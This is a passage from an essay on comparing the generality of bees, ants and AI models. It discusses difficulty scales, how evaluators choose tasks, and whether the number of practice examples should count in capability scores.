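The 2021 paper shows mathematically that if two systems are perfectly general, the one with at least as much capability can do everything the other can. For "bee level" to be a single point on the scale, bees would have to be perfectly general, passing every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it. The evidence so far gives no reason to expect this.

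"Insect level" would be even vaguer than "human level", because insect species differ in what they can learn. In an experiment reported by AI Impacts, ants learned to choose an odour that differed from the first one they smelled, getting it right 65% of the time, but never did better than chance at choosing the same odour. Honeybees can learn both rules.

Results from bees can still be useful as points on separate scales. An evaluator could say, for example, that a model can match up to 40 items and honeybees up to three, as long as the tests are similar and each suits its subject. The bee figures are provisional, because a better procedure could raise any of them, as using quinine did for telling similar colours apart. For an overall comparison, an evaluator could show the bee's results and the model's side by side, without reducing either to a single number.

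### People still choose the tasks

A test that doesn't use human scores still depends on human judgment, because someone has to decide that it should include matching and ordering but not recognising a hive by its smell. The program that wrote the rules for C-test ONE selected its own themes, but it took them from human culture, such as chess openings.

The choice of difficulty measure can also change which program ranks as most general. The 2021 paper found this when it analysed 419 programs that identified iris species from flower measurements. It used two reasonable definitions of a hard case, one based on how many similar flowers belonged to other species and the other on how many questions a decision tree needed to identify the flower.

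This objection is largely correct, and no formula can answer it. An evaluator can reduce the problem by publishing the tasks and difficulty scale before testing, then reporting how the results change under other reasonable choices. For example, the evaluator should report whether a system's generality falls sharply when one kind of task is removed. Asking people who study different animals to propose tasks would also help, because a specialist in ants will think of problems that a mathematician won't.

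A scale can still be independent of people in a narrower sense. Once the evaluator has chosen the tasks, a bee's score for remembering three items doesn't depend on how many items people can remember. If the score were based on a human average, testing a new group of volunteers could change it.

### Should practice count in the score?

A honeybee can learn a rewarded colour in about three visits but may need 60 or more to learn a rule, so how capable it appears depends on when the experimenter stops training. Similarly, how capable an AI model appears depends on how many examples it gets before a test.

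The 2021 paper distinguishes what a subject can do now from its potential, meaning what it could learn to do. Subjects can rank differently on the two, as the invented figures below show.

| System | Capability with no examples | After 5 examples | After 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Second | 1 | 4 | 6 |

The first system is the better choice for someone who can't provide examples, but the second overtakes it after five. Someone who thinks of generality as the ability to take on new kinds of tasks will probably care more about the second system's rapid improvement than about its poor start.

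One could subtract points for each example a system needs, but this requires deciding how many examples are worth one level of difficulty, and there is no natural answer. Equal numbers of examples are also not equivalent across systems, because examples contain different amounts of information. A bee learns from one visit whether one choice brought sugar, while a written example for a language model can include the full answer and an explanation.

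Experience from before the test is even harder to count. A language model may have read thousands of similar puzzles, and bees evolved to learn about colours and odours. A score that adjusted for all of this would depend mostly on guesses. It seems better to measure capability after several fixed amounts of practice, as in the table, and describe the earlier training separately.

Evaluators can also vary how much a task relies on prior knowledge. For C-test ONE, Hernández-Orallo asked for rules that varied in the number of facts to recall (retrievals) and operations to carry out (transformations). Success fell clearly as the number of operations rose (−0.60) but was only weakly related to the number of facts (−0.16). The models tended to fail on rules with many operations and few facts. These rules are also the closest to what bees and ants face in a maze, where there are few facts to know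 and they have to work out a pattern from what they have just experienced.
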